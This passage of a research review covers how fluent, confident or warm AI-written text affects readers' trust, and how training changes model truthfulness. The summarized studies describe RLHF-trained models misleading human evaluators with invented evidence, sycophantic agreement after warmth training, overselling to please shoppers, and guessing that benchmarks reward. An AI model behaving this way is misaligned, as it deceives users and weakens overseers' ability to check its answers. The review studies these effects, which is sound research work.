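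A later analysis of 60 experiments by Bennett and McLaughlin (2024) confirmed the effect but found that it was mild and varied a good deal between studies. It was stronger for text than for brain images, and stronger when people rated their satisfaction or understanding than when they rated how convincing an argument was or gave verdicts as mock jurors. Readers may therefore find an explanation more satisfying without being much more persuaded by it.

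Eriksson (2012) found a similar effect with mathematics. In *The nonsense math effect*, 200 people with postgraduate degrees judged the quality of research from two abstracts, one of which had an added sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper. Of those with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, 62% rated the abstract with the equation higher, compared with 46% of those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. The experiment used only two abstracts and one equation, so it cannot show how general the effect is, but the role of expertise matches what Weisberg and colleagues found.

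In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) asked 280 students to rate the profundity of grammatical but meaningless sentences. A computer had assembled them from vague buzzwords, producing sentences such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 2.6, and about a quarter of the students gave an average of 3 or more. Further samples in the paper responded similarly. The experiment does not show that grand wording makes a factual claim more believable, because the students rated only profundity and there were no plain versions of the sentences for comparison.

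### Needless long words

Oppenheimer (2006) found that using needlessly long words can make readers think less of an author. His paper, *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, reports five experiments. In the first, 71 Stanford students read essays from applicants to a graduate program in English. He made some essays more complex by replacing words with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. The more complex an essay was, the less willing students were to admit its author. In another experiment, he simplified the long words in a dissertation abstract, and readers judged its author more intelligent.

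The final experiment concerns the theory that people discount ease or difficulty when they can see its cause. Participants read a text in faint print. When the printer was obviously low on toner, they did not hold the difficulty against the author and even overcorrected in the author's favor.

These findings can be reconciled with the ones on neuroscience and equations, because Oppenheimer swapped words without adding information, whereas Weisberg and colleagues and Eriksson added what looked like evidence. Readers may find a brain scan or a formula impressive and long words alone off-putting. If so, changing "a five-day course" to "a five-day antimicrobial regimen" could make the false claim about influenza little more convincing, while adding "clinical trials show" could make it much more so. No experiment described here compares the two kinds of change directly, and Oppenheimer asked about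 the author's intelligence, not the truth of the text.

### Does ease make people worse at spotting falsehoods?

Easy reading might make people less careful. In one well-known experiment, researchers asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People were more likely to notice that it should have been Noah when the question was in a hard-to-read font. If this held generally, readers would be more careful with clumsy writing than with polished writing. But Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025) point out in *Processing of veracity cues* that later research has cast doubt on the benefits of difficult fonts, which may simply attract attention by looking unusual.

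Fort and Shulman (2024), in *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*, tested the question with 1,019 participants, who first did either an easy or a difficult task. Some read an article on technology regulation in either simple or elaborate words, and others listed either two or eight leaders of technology companies. Everyone then judged the same 20 statements, 12 of them false, on subjects from celebrities to health. Participants rated the easy tasks as easier, with an average of 4.85 out of 7 against 3.71 for the difficult ones.

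Accuracy was almost identical after the easy and difficult tasks, with d′ scores of 0.98 and 0.99 respectively. A d′ of zero means someone is guessing, and the score rises as people get better at telling true from false. Someone with a score of 1 and no bias towards either answer would be right about 69% of the time.

Fort and Shulman argue that finding a task easy can help people detect misinformation by making them more confident that they understand current events. People who found the task easier reported more of this confidence, and more confident people were more accurate, though they were also more inclined to answer "true". The effect of ease on accuracy through confidence was tiny, at 0.01 to 0.02 on the d′ scale. Fort and Shulman also measured confidence after people had judged the statements, so doing well may have made them confident. They advise treating the result with skepticism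 until another experiment establishes which came first.

The near-identical scores are the more reliable finding. They suggest that a general feeling of ease does not make people much better or worse at judging what they read next. But the false statements were the same in every condition, so the experiment does not show what happens when the falsehood itself reads well.

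## How training makes false answers convincing

A pretrained model can only guess at facts that its training text barely mentions, but its probabilities, which readers don't see, still help show which answers are guesses. According to OpenAI, the pretrained version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Its calibration got worse after reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains a model towards highly rated answers.

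Worse calibration is not always a fault. The bound that Kalai and colleagues proved is, in full,

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ.

The misclassification rate is how often the model's probabilities fail to separate valid texts from errors. The ratio |V| / |E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of wrong ones, which is 1/364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures a form of miscalibration. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, and errors are then unavoidable wherever the facts follow no pattern. A model that replaced every guess with "I don't know" would have a large δ and make no errors. But training could also increase δ by making bad guesses more probable, so the outcome depends on what the later stages reward.

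Some researchers think hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can give the correct answer for every possible input. OpenAI replies that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. The two positions are compatible, because a model that says "I don't know" gives neither a correct answer nor a false one.

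### Why guessing pays

Developers compare models on tests, and most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns 0, so guessing never lowers its score. For example, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being a particular person's birthday. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that guesses scores about 2.7 points and gives about 997 false birthdays. A model that always declines ranks lower because it scores 0, even though it gives no false answers.

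Taking away L points for each wrong answer changes this. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − L(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

OpenAI examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contained a hallucination.

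Of the two OpenAI models compared at the start of this report, such scoring ranks o4-mini higher, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers on SimpleQA. It answered 24% of questions correctly, compared with 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4, both below the 0 that a model would get by declining every question.

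The arithmetic explains why a developer might choose a model that guesses, but it is not direct evidence that test scores made any model guess. OpenAI says that tests encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations. Stronger evidence would come from training two copies of a model, one under each scoring rule, and comparing them.

### What raters miss

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training makes the first model more likely to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If raters regularly overlook some kind of mistake, the training won't discourage it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible made-up answer can earn more reward than "I don't know".

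In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested what raters notice. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 texts, most of them written by models, for ten kinds of error, and another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Grammar and spelling errors appeared in under 1% of texts, too few to have a measurable influence. Raters choosing between models' answers can therefore hardly be going by grammar, because nearly all the answers are grammatical, but the answers still vary in tone.

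In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or assertively, and checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. The researchers found fewer errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers reported more. Instructions to use technical language did not significantly change how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

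Assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This may be partly because better answers sound more assured. The researchers were also not neutral judges of errors in their own experiment. Llama 2 13B, which its developer had trained on a large amount of human feedback, was more assertive than other models whose answers scored equally well. This is only weak evidence that RLHF makes models assertive, because the models differed in many other ways.

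### Wrong answers that pass inspection

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after RLHF. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of nearly 4,000 words and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and they could run it.

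RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators accepted many more of the wrong answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests of the program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

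The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking answers written after RLHF as those written before it. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF.

RLHF made mistakes harder to catch with the checks evaluators used, sometimes by making the output less polished. On the reading task, the models' arguments became more consistent and their invented evidence more plausible. Before RLHF, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After RLHF, one model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic figures, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason for agreeing. On the programming task, the code became harder to read. Evaluators who couldn't follow it relied on running a few tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

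Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. The main experiments show that ordinary RLHF can make false answers more convincing, but they used small models that are now old and gave people three minutes, which is too short to read the whole passage. We can't tell from these experiments how often a current model would mislead an expert with time to check.

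### Indifference to truth

RLHF might damage a model's information about what is true, or it might only weaken the link between that information and what the model asserts. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these two effects apart. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for its truth.

The "Bullshit Index" uses two measurements for each statement. The first, p, is the probability the model assigns to the statement being true when asked about it in a multiple-choice question. The second, y, is 1 if the model asserts the statement in its answer and 0 if it denies it. The index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between p and y.

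Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is about 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts the first and third instead, r falls to 0.14 and the index rises to 0.86. A model that consistently asserted the opposite of what its probabilities indicated would have a negative r, but its index would also be near 0 because its claims would still depend on its probabilities.

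In the main experiment, an assistant in a simulated shop helped a user choose among three products. The researchers controlled what information the assistant had about whether the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted. They compared Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. When the information showed that the product lacked the feature, the share of answers claiming it had the feature rose from 12% to 68%. When there was no information, the share rose from 21% to 85%. The index rose by 0.285, and the model's probabilities seem to have changed much less than its claims.

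A large effect was likely in this setting because rewarding a shopper's immediate satisfaction invites overselling. In the shop, four kinds of misleading language increased by 27% to 58%. On two tests covering other kinds of advice and politics, they increased by only 4% to 10%. The experiment supports the conclusion that training for quick satisfaction can produce unsupported good news. That is narrower than the claim by Zhang and colleagues, who cite this research when they describe generated text as "optimized to bypass human epistemic vigilance".

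One of the four kinds, "empty rhetoric", is fluent text that adds no information. It had no detectable effect on the quality of purchase decisions, either before or after RLHF. Unsupported claims and true but misleading statements both led to worse decisions, and the harm from the misleading statements nearly doubled after RLHF. However, a language model labelled the texts, and people often disagreed with each other about the same labels.

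### Friendlier models make more mistakes

A change of tone can affect accuracy even without human ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took five models, including GPT-4o, and trained them on real conversations with the replies rewritten to sound warmer. The rewritten replies were supposed to keep the same content. The researchers then gave the original and warm models about 1,600 questions:

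| Subject | Increase in errors after warmth training, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the original models, which ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the model and subject. The gap was 11.9 points when users said they were sad and 11 points when they stated a false belief. In an illustration from the paper, a user who feels low says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

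Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise replies. Error rates in these models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals to 13 points lower, so further training alone doesn't explain the warm models' mistakes. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

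The researchers suspected that models learn to link warmth with agreement because people who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting others. Their results fit this explanation but do not prove it. The study did not measure whether readers believed the answers. In experiments that do, having a model produce the same text in two tones may also change the facts it states.

### Why researchers score harm and coherence separately

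Some training makes models harmful as well as inaccurate. Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can lead it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they call emergent misalignment. These answers are hard to count because the training can also damage the model's language, and a judge may give gibberish a low score for ethics even though it expresses no harmful view.

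Betley and colleagues, who described emergent misalignment in 2025, had a second model give each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. Later studies use the same method. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts an answer as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

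Dropping incoherent answers can reverse a result. Suppose a mild intervention leaves 90 of 100 answers coherent, 27 of them misaligned, while a strong one leaves 10 coherent, all misaligned. In this invented example, the stronger intervention lowers the share of misaligned answers from 27% to 10% of all answers but raises it from 30% to 100% of coherent ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind that altered a model's internal activity by increasing amounts. At the highest level, every remaining coherent answer was misaligned.

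A false answer can get a high coherence score. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the judge's instructions allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100 but also reserve that score for answers without hallucinations, which makes them hard to apply to a fluent falsehood. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a more recent benchmark, scores behavior and coherence separately and puts refusals in a separate category. It also sets aside answers for which the judge gives less than 25% probability to either a valid score or a refusal. None of these methods measures whether readers would find a coherent harmful answer more believable than a clumsy one.

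### Newer models and declining to answer

Training after pretraining can also make models more truthful. OpenAI cites earlier studies in which RLHF and related methods made models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can probably recognize a well-known myth more easily than a wrong date in an obscure biography, so training would plausibly remove the myth first.

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from late 2025 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The shares of wrong and declined answers below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point or two because of rounding.

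| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | Declined, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy, but it declined to answer so often that it moves up to second if each wrong answer loses a point. The safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers by about two-thirds but also lowered its accuracy by 10 points. A developer judged on accuracy alone would have a reason not to use the safeguard.

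The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question. All four models declined more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, and the safeguard now improved their scores under every rule. But without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when a wrong answer lost them 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better to decline every question.

These figures don't show how often chatbots are wrong in everyday use. SimpleQA's questions cover obscure details, such as the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico, and the researchers used each model's default settings without trying to make the comparison fair. Developers have also released newer models, and hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early language models.

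## Experiments that vary the wording of model-written text

Researchers test how readers respond to different kinds of writing by telling a language model to write longer, more confident or friendlier answers. But the model writes a new text each time, so a change of tone may also change the content.

Rewriting the answers by hand avoids this problem. For *Chatbots language design* (2021), researchers compared two collections of conversations between tourists and tourist assistants, identified how their language differed, and wrote pairs of replies that gave the same information in the two styles. Participants were told that a chatbot had produced every reply, and they rated the replies for appropriateness, credibility and overall experience. Their ratings depended on the style, so wording can affect how people judge a chatbot even when the information stays the same. But no language model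 wrote these replies, and the experiment compared a more suitable style with a less suitable one, not good writing with bad.

### Text that passes through many models

Several models may handle a text before anyone reads it, for instance when one program summarizes a news report and another rewrites the summary. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, simulated this with the model Gemini 3 Flash. They gave it a text and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model did the same with the result, and so on for 100 steps. A final copy then rewrote the text for a human reader. The researchers tested five kinds of text, and for each kind, about 200 people read either the original or the relayed version.

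One set of texts was about artificial sweeteners and weight control. The originals made the same factual claims in 55 to 60 words, but some hedged heavily ("remains speculative") and others were absurdly certain ("mathematical fact"). Each participant read one hedged and one assertive text, either both in the original or both after relaying, and answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Average rating | Hedged, original | Hedged, relayed | Assertive, original | Assertive, relayed |
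|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Trustworthy | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| Convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Appropriately confident | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| Would share the text | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.10 | 3.65 |
| Would use sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Readers found the relayed texts more credible and were more willing to share them, but they were no more willing to use sweeteners. Willingness to use sweeteners was slightly lower after the hedged text, though the drop was just short of statistical significance.

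The reason for the higher ratings is unclear. Greater confidence can't fully explain them, because relaying made the hedged texts more assertive and the assertive texts less so. On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the originals ranged from 2.4 to 7.2, and the relayed versions all ended up near 4.4. Readers may prefer a moderate tone. They may also have disliked the strange phrases that the researchers used to make the originals extreme.

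Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that relaying polished the texts, but none of the six questions was about writing quality. One of the ten originals was already moderate in tone. If readers had rated it too, the researchers could have compared it with the relayed versions to see whether anything besides the moderate tone made a difference.

Relaying also removed information. The researchers tracked 26 details in a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate libraries, and on average fewer than nine remained. Most of the loss occurred in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always remained, but quotations, percentages and hedges soon disappeared, and the article shrank to about 50 words. Readers of the relayed version answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for readers of the original. They noticed that information was missing, since they rated the relayed version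 less informative (2.86 against 3.49 out of 7).

Other texts made a worse impression after relaying. Fairness ratings for an originally balanced discussion of whether a university should host a controversial speaker fell from 6.46 to 4.46, although readers' support for hosting the speaker hardly changed. Personal posts about a career change seemed much less genuine, with ratings falling from 5.25 to 3.72 for a calm post and from 6.02 to 4.74 for an emotional one. A model's usual style may improve readers' impression of an explanation of sweeteners but worsen their impression of a message from a friend.

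Few real texts go through 100 rewritings, and the researchers did not test how readers respond after only one or two. The experiment is good evidence that a model's rewriting can make a text more credible while removing facts, but it does not show that better prose caused the increase in credibility.

### Weaker and stronger models

Researchers can also compare models of different sizes, since small models make more grammatical mistakes and wander off the subject. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2022) did this with GPT-2 in the Cornell experiments, reported in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*. Readers mostly could not tell the model's news stories from human ones, but the stories did little to change their views on foreign policy. As in the sweetener experiment, readers could find a text credible without being persuaded by it.

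Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) made a much larger comparison in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*. They had 24 models write messages of about 200 words in favor of ten positions on US policy, such as abolishing the electoral college. The models ranged from one with 70 million parameters to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then the leading models. The researchers had trained the 22 smaller models on the same 10,000 instruction-following examples so that differences in later training would not distort the comparison among them.

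Of the 25,982 American adults who took part, 75% read a message from one of the models, 5% read one by a person, and 20% read none. All then rated their support for the position from 0 to 100. A message from an average-sized model raised support by 5.8 points.

Larger models were more persuasive, but the advantage grew slowly. The estimated gain from using a larger model was

gain in points = 1.26 × ln(size of larger model / size of smaller model).

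Persuasiveness rose by about 2.9 points with each tenfold increase in parameters, whether from 1 billion to 10 billion or from 10 billion to 100 billion. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did about as well as the two leading models, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

To find out why size helped, the researchers gave each message one point for mostly correct spelling, punctuation and grammar, one for keeping to the topic, and one for arguing for the assigned position. Models that averaged 2 points or less were not persuasive, but persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Once the researchers controlled for this score, model size no longer made a significant difference. Length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, and moral or emotional language did not reliably predict how persuasive a model was.

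This might suggest that readers reward polish up to a basic standard and care little about further improvement. The score measures more than polish, however. Suppose a model writes 30 well-written messages but argues for the wrong side in 10 of them, and each message moves readers 9 points towards whatever it argues for. The model's average effect on support for the assigned position is

(20 × 9 − 10 × 9) / 30 = 3 points.

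A model that always argued for the right side would have an average effect of 9 points. In this invented case, the two models write equally well, but the first scores 2.67 and the second 3. The first is less persuasive only because it argues for the wrong side.

The researchers also did not plan this analysis in advance. They could not assign the scores at random, so other differences could explain the result. For example, a model that keeps to the subject may also choose better arguments. They advise holding the explanation "lightly".

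Even so, better prose alone seems less likely to make short messages much more persuasive, since the two leading models already had perfect scores. But the messages argued for policies, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would believe a false statement about medicine.

### Longer and more confident answers

Models' answers also differ in length and in how sure they sound. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of both. They asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model had answered a question correctly, using only the explanation it gave. The model chose each answer before writing an explanation for it, so the researchers could change the explanation without changing the answer.

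In the first set of experiments, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. In the paper's illustration of this gap, the model gives its answer a 46% probability of being right, a reader who sees only the explanation puts it at 95%, and the answer is wrong.

The choice of questions probably accounts for some of the overestimate. The researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would have expected higher accuracy. The overestimate may therefore be smaller in daily use, although readers evidently could not tell from the explanations which answers were doubtful.

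In the second set, 179 people read explanations that combined three lengths with three levels of expressed confidence. Both features influenced their estimates. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though those answers were no more accurate. A long explanation may look like more work or contain more apparent reasons, so this is not purely an effect of style. But most participants lacked the knowledge to judge those reasons.

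The researchers then examined what would happen if the wording matched the model's own probabilities, so that an uncertain model sounded uncertain. Readers' estimates became more accurate, and readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An invented example shows how one change can do both. Suppose a model gives 100 answers that are each 90% likely to be right and 100 that are each 30% likely to be right. It will get about 60% of them right. If every explanation sounds equally sure, readers might give every answer an 80% chance of being right. They then overestimate the model by 20 points and can't tell which answers to doubt. If hedging lowers their estimate for the weaker answers to 40%, their average estimate falls to 60%, which matches the model's accuracy, and they trust the better answers twice as much as the weaker ones.

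Expressed confidence can be a more useful cue to accuracy than grammar or spelling. A model can spell correctly whether or not its answer is right, but it can reserve "I'm not sure" for answers it is likely to get wrong. Training that rewards confidence regardless of accuracy, as the previous section described, removes this cue.

The choice of hedge may matter too. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine that used a language model. When its answers included first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers themselves. This seems to be mainly because they followed fewer of the wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically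 significant. This doesn't establish that first-person phrases work better, because two effects of nearly the same size can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance.

### Citations and explanations

Citations let readers check an answer, but they may also reassure people who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had participants ask questions and read answers from a commercial chatbot. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant, and others were random.

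People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. This is strong evidence that readers respond to the appearance of support, since a random citation doesn't support the answer. A chatbot could make "antibiotics cure influenza" look better supported by linking to a real paper about something else, and readers wouldn't know unless they opened the link.

Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. They may have discovered that the citations were irrelevant, but people who already doubted an answer would also have been more likely to check. Because participants chose whether to check, the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from checking. Ding and colleagues also measured trust in the answers rather than changes in what people believed about the subject.

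A model can also write reasons for a false conclusion. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models*, with 589 participants who made 11,780 judgments of news headlines. An AI system labelled headlines true or false, sometimes with an explanation, which could be honest or deceptive.

Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones more than wrong labels alone did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations, possibly because the writer of a false explanation can invent whatever facts would be most convincing, while an honest writer has to use the evidence that exists. That advantage would come from the content, so it would remain even if both explanations were equally well written.

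Readers found explanations less credible and were misled by them less when the logic was invalid. This is evidence that readers don't judge by fluency alone, because a model can write an invalid argument as smoothly as a valid one. They could presumably notice when a conclusion didn't follow from the reasons given, but not when an otherwise coherent argument relied on an invented fact.

This fits the result of Wen and colleagues' reading task, where training made wrong answers more convincing partly by making the arguments consistent. Consistency is a form of coherence, and it may matter more than sentence-level polish when readers judge an argument on an unfamiliar subject. Neither experiment compared consistency with polish directly. To do that, researchers would have to write four versions of each argument, combining sound or faulty logic with smooth or clumsy sentences.

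### Friendly and conversational chatbots

A chatbot can also gain trust by talking like a person. As McVerry reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026), Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list and received an answer containing false information, in either a more or a less conversational style. They then rated the chatbot's credibility.

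People who received the more conversational answers found the information more credible, even when it was as implausible as a claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Liao and Sundar attribute this partly to a weakening of the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines lack human qualities such as intuition. If they are right, the conversational style worked by changing how people saw the chatbot, and the quality of the prose may not have mattered.

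The experiment also tested ways to encourage checking. Some people saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to check it before going on, some could choose whether to click the button, and some had no such option. The warning icon did not reduce trust. Only people who clicked the button became more skeptical. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it.

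People who chose to check may have been more suspicious to begin with, but this can't explain an effect among people who were required to check. McVerry does not give separate results for the two kinds of check or say how large the effects were. Every answer contained misinformation, so the ratings can't show whether people who checked became better at separating true from false or just more skeptical of the chatbot.

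*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) likewise found that people agreed with a chatbot's incorrect answers more often when it had a warm style. Participants could use fact-checking tools, but some always used them and others never did. Whether they checked depended on characteristics of the user. People who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, although they may also have been more careful in other ways.

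Warmth could therefore cause harm in two ways, by making users more likely to accept wrong answers and by making wrong answers more common. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm also made them less accurate. Suppose an ordinary chatbot gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and its users accept half of those, so they end up with 10 false beliefs. If a warm version gets 27 wrong and users accept 60% of them, they end up with about 16. These figures are invented, except that the increase in errors is close to the average that Ibrahim and colleagues measured. No experiment described here has measured both effects in the same chatbot.

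Friendly wording does not always make people more gullible. *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, reports an experiment using a difficult quiz in which people were less susceptible to a chatbot's hallucinations when it was polite. Politeness, warmth and a conversational style are different, even if one chatbot can have all three. Politeness might make people feel freer to disagree, while warmth might make disagreement feel unkind. This is speculative, but the conflicting results are a reason not to treat every pleasant style as a danger.

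### Trust in the wording or in the machine

People may accept a fluent wrong answer because it reads well or because they trust the system that produced it. Euro Security's *When machines seem more credible than humans* (2026) describes a study from the University of Waterloo and University College London in which people rated responses from AI systems as more credible than human responses, even when the content was identical. Wording can't explain that difference, so these readers must have been responding to the source.

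Comparisons of chatbots with human writers are hard to interpret when readers know which is which, because a preference for the chatbot's answer may have nothing to do with its prose. To separate the two influences, researchers could prepare a polished and a clumsy version of the same answer. They would tell half the readers of each version that a chatbot wrote it and the other half that a person did. If polish helps equally under both labels, the advantage comes from the writing. If clumsy answers labelled as a chatbot's do as well as polished ones, most of the advantage comes from the chatbot's reputation.

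In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied how far people rely on a chatbot's answers. They gave 1,372 people problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly.

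In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people who worked alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the chatbot's answer with little scrutiny. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when they were wrong. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback on each problem did not eliminate the effect.

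These problems are short enough for most people to check, so the result is more worrying than it would be for obscure medical questions. But the experiment varied whether the chatbot's answers were correct, not how well they were written. Participants may have relied on the chatbot because they found its explanations persuasive, trusted its ability, or wanted to save effort. Those who trusted AI more also relied on it more, which suggests that trust played a part. Wording could still have had an effect, since people may trust chatbots partly because they have read so many fluent answers.

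In *Chatboturile AI au un efect periculos, dar pe care nici nu-l realizăm*, a Romanian opinion article, Dumitrescu and Cozmei (2026) discuss a study by researchers at the University of Milano-Bicocca, the École Normale Supérieure and Sapienza University. The study suggests that access to a chatbot makes people less likely to say "I don't know". This could increase the number of wrong answers even if people were no more inclined to believe any particular one. Someone who would have left 40 questions out of 100 blank, but instead answers those 40 with a chatbot that is right 70% of the time, gives 28 more correct answers and 12 more wrong ones. Clumsier prose from the chatbot would prevent those 12 mistakes only if it made the person leave the questions blank.

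## Trials of model-written falsehoods and persuasive conversations

Starting with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, researchers have tested whether readers believe falsehoods written by language models as readily as those written by people. The answer matters to propagandists considering replacing human writers with a model. In more recent trials, people argue with a model instead of reading text it wrote.

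### Model-written and human-written falsehoods

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, collected 220 tweets on eleven subjects that attract misinformation, including whether antibiotics work against viruses. Twitter users wrote half of them and GPT-3 the other half, and half of each set were false. They then asked 697 people which tweets were true:

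| Writer | True tweets judged true | False tweets judged true | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 72% | 8% | 64 points |
| GPT-3 | 84% | 11% | 73 points |

People believed GPT-3's false tweets slightly more often than human-written ones, a difference of three percentage points. For true tweets the difference was twelve points, so people separated true from false better when the model did the writing. Spitale and colleagues suggest that the model's tweets were easier to understand. People did judge them faster, in about 20 seconds on average against 26, but the two sets of tweets made different claims, so the wording may not be the reason. The researchers also left out tweets in which GPT-3 had not followed their instructions, which happened with 22 of 102 requests for a falsehood.

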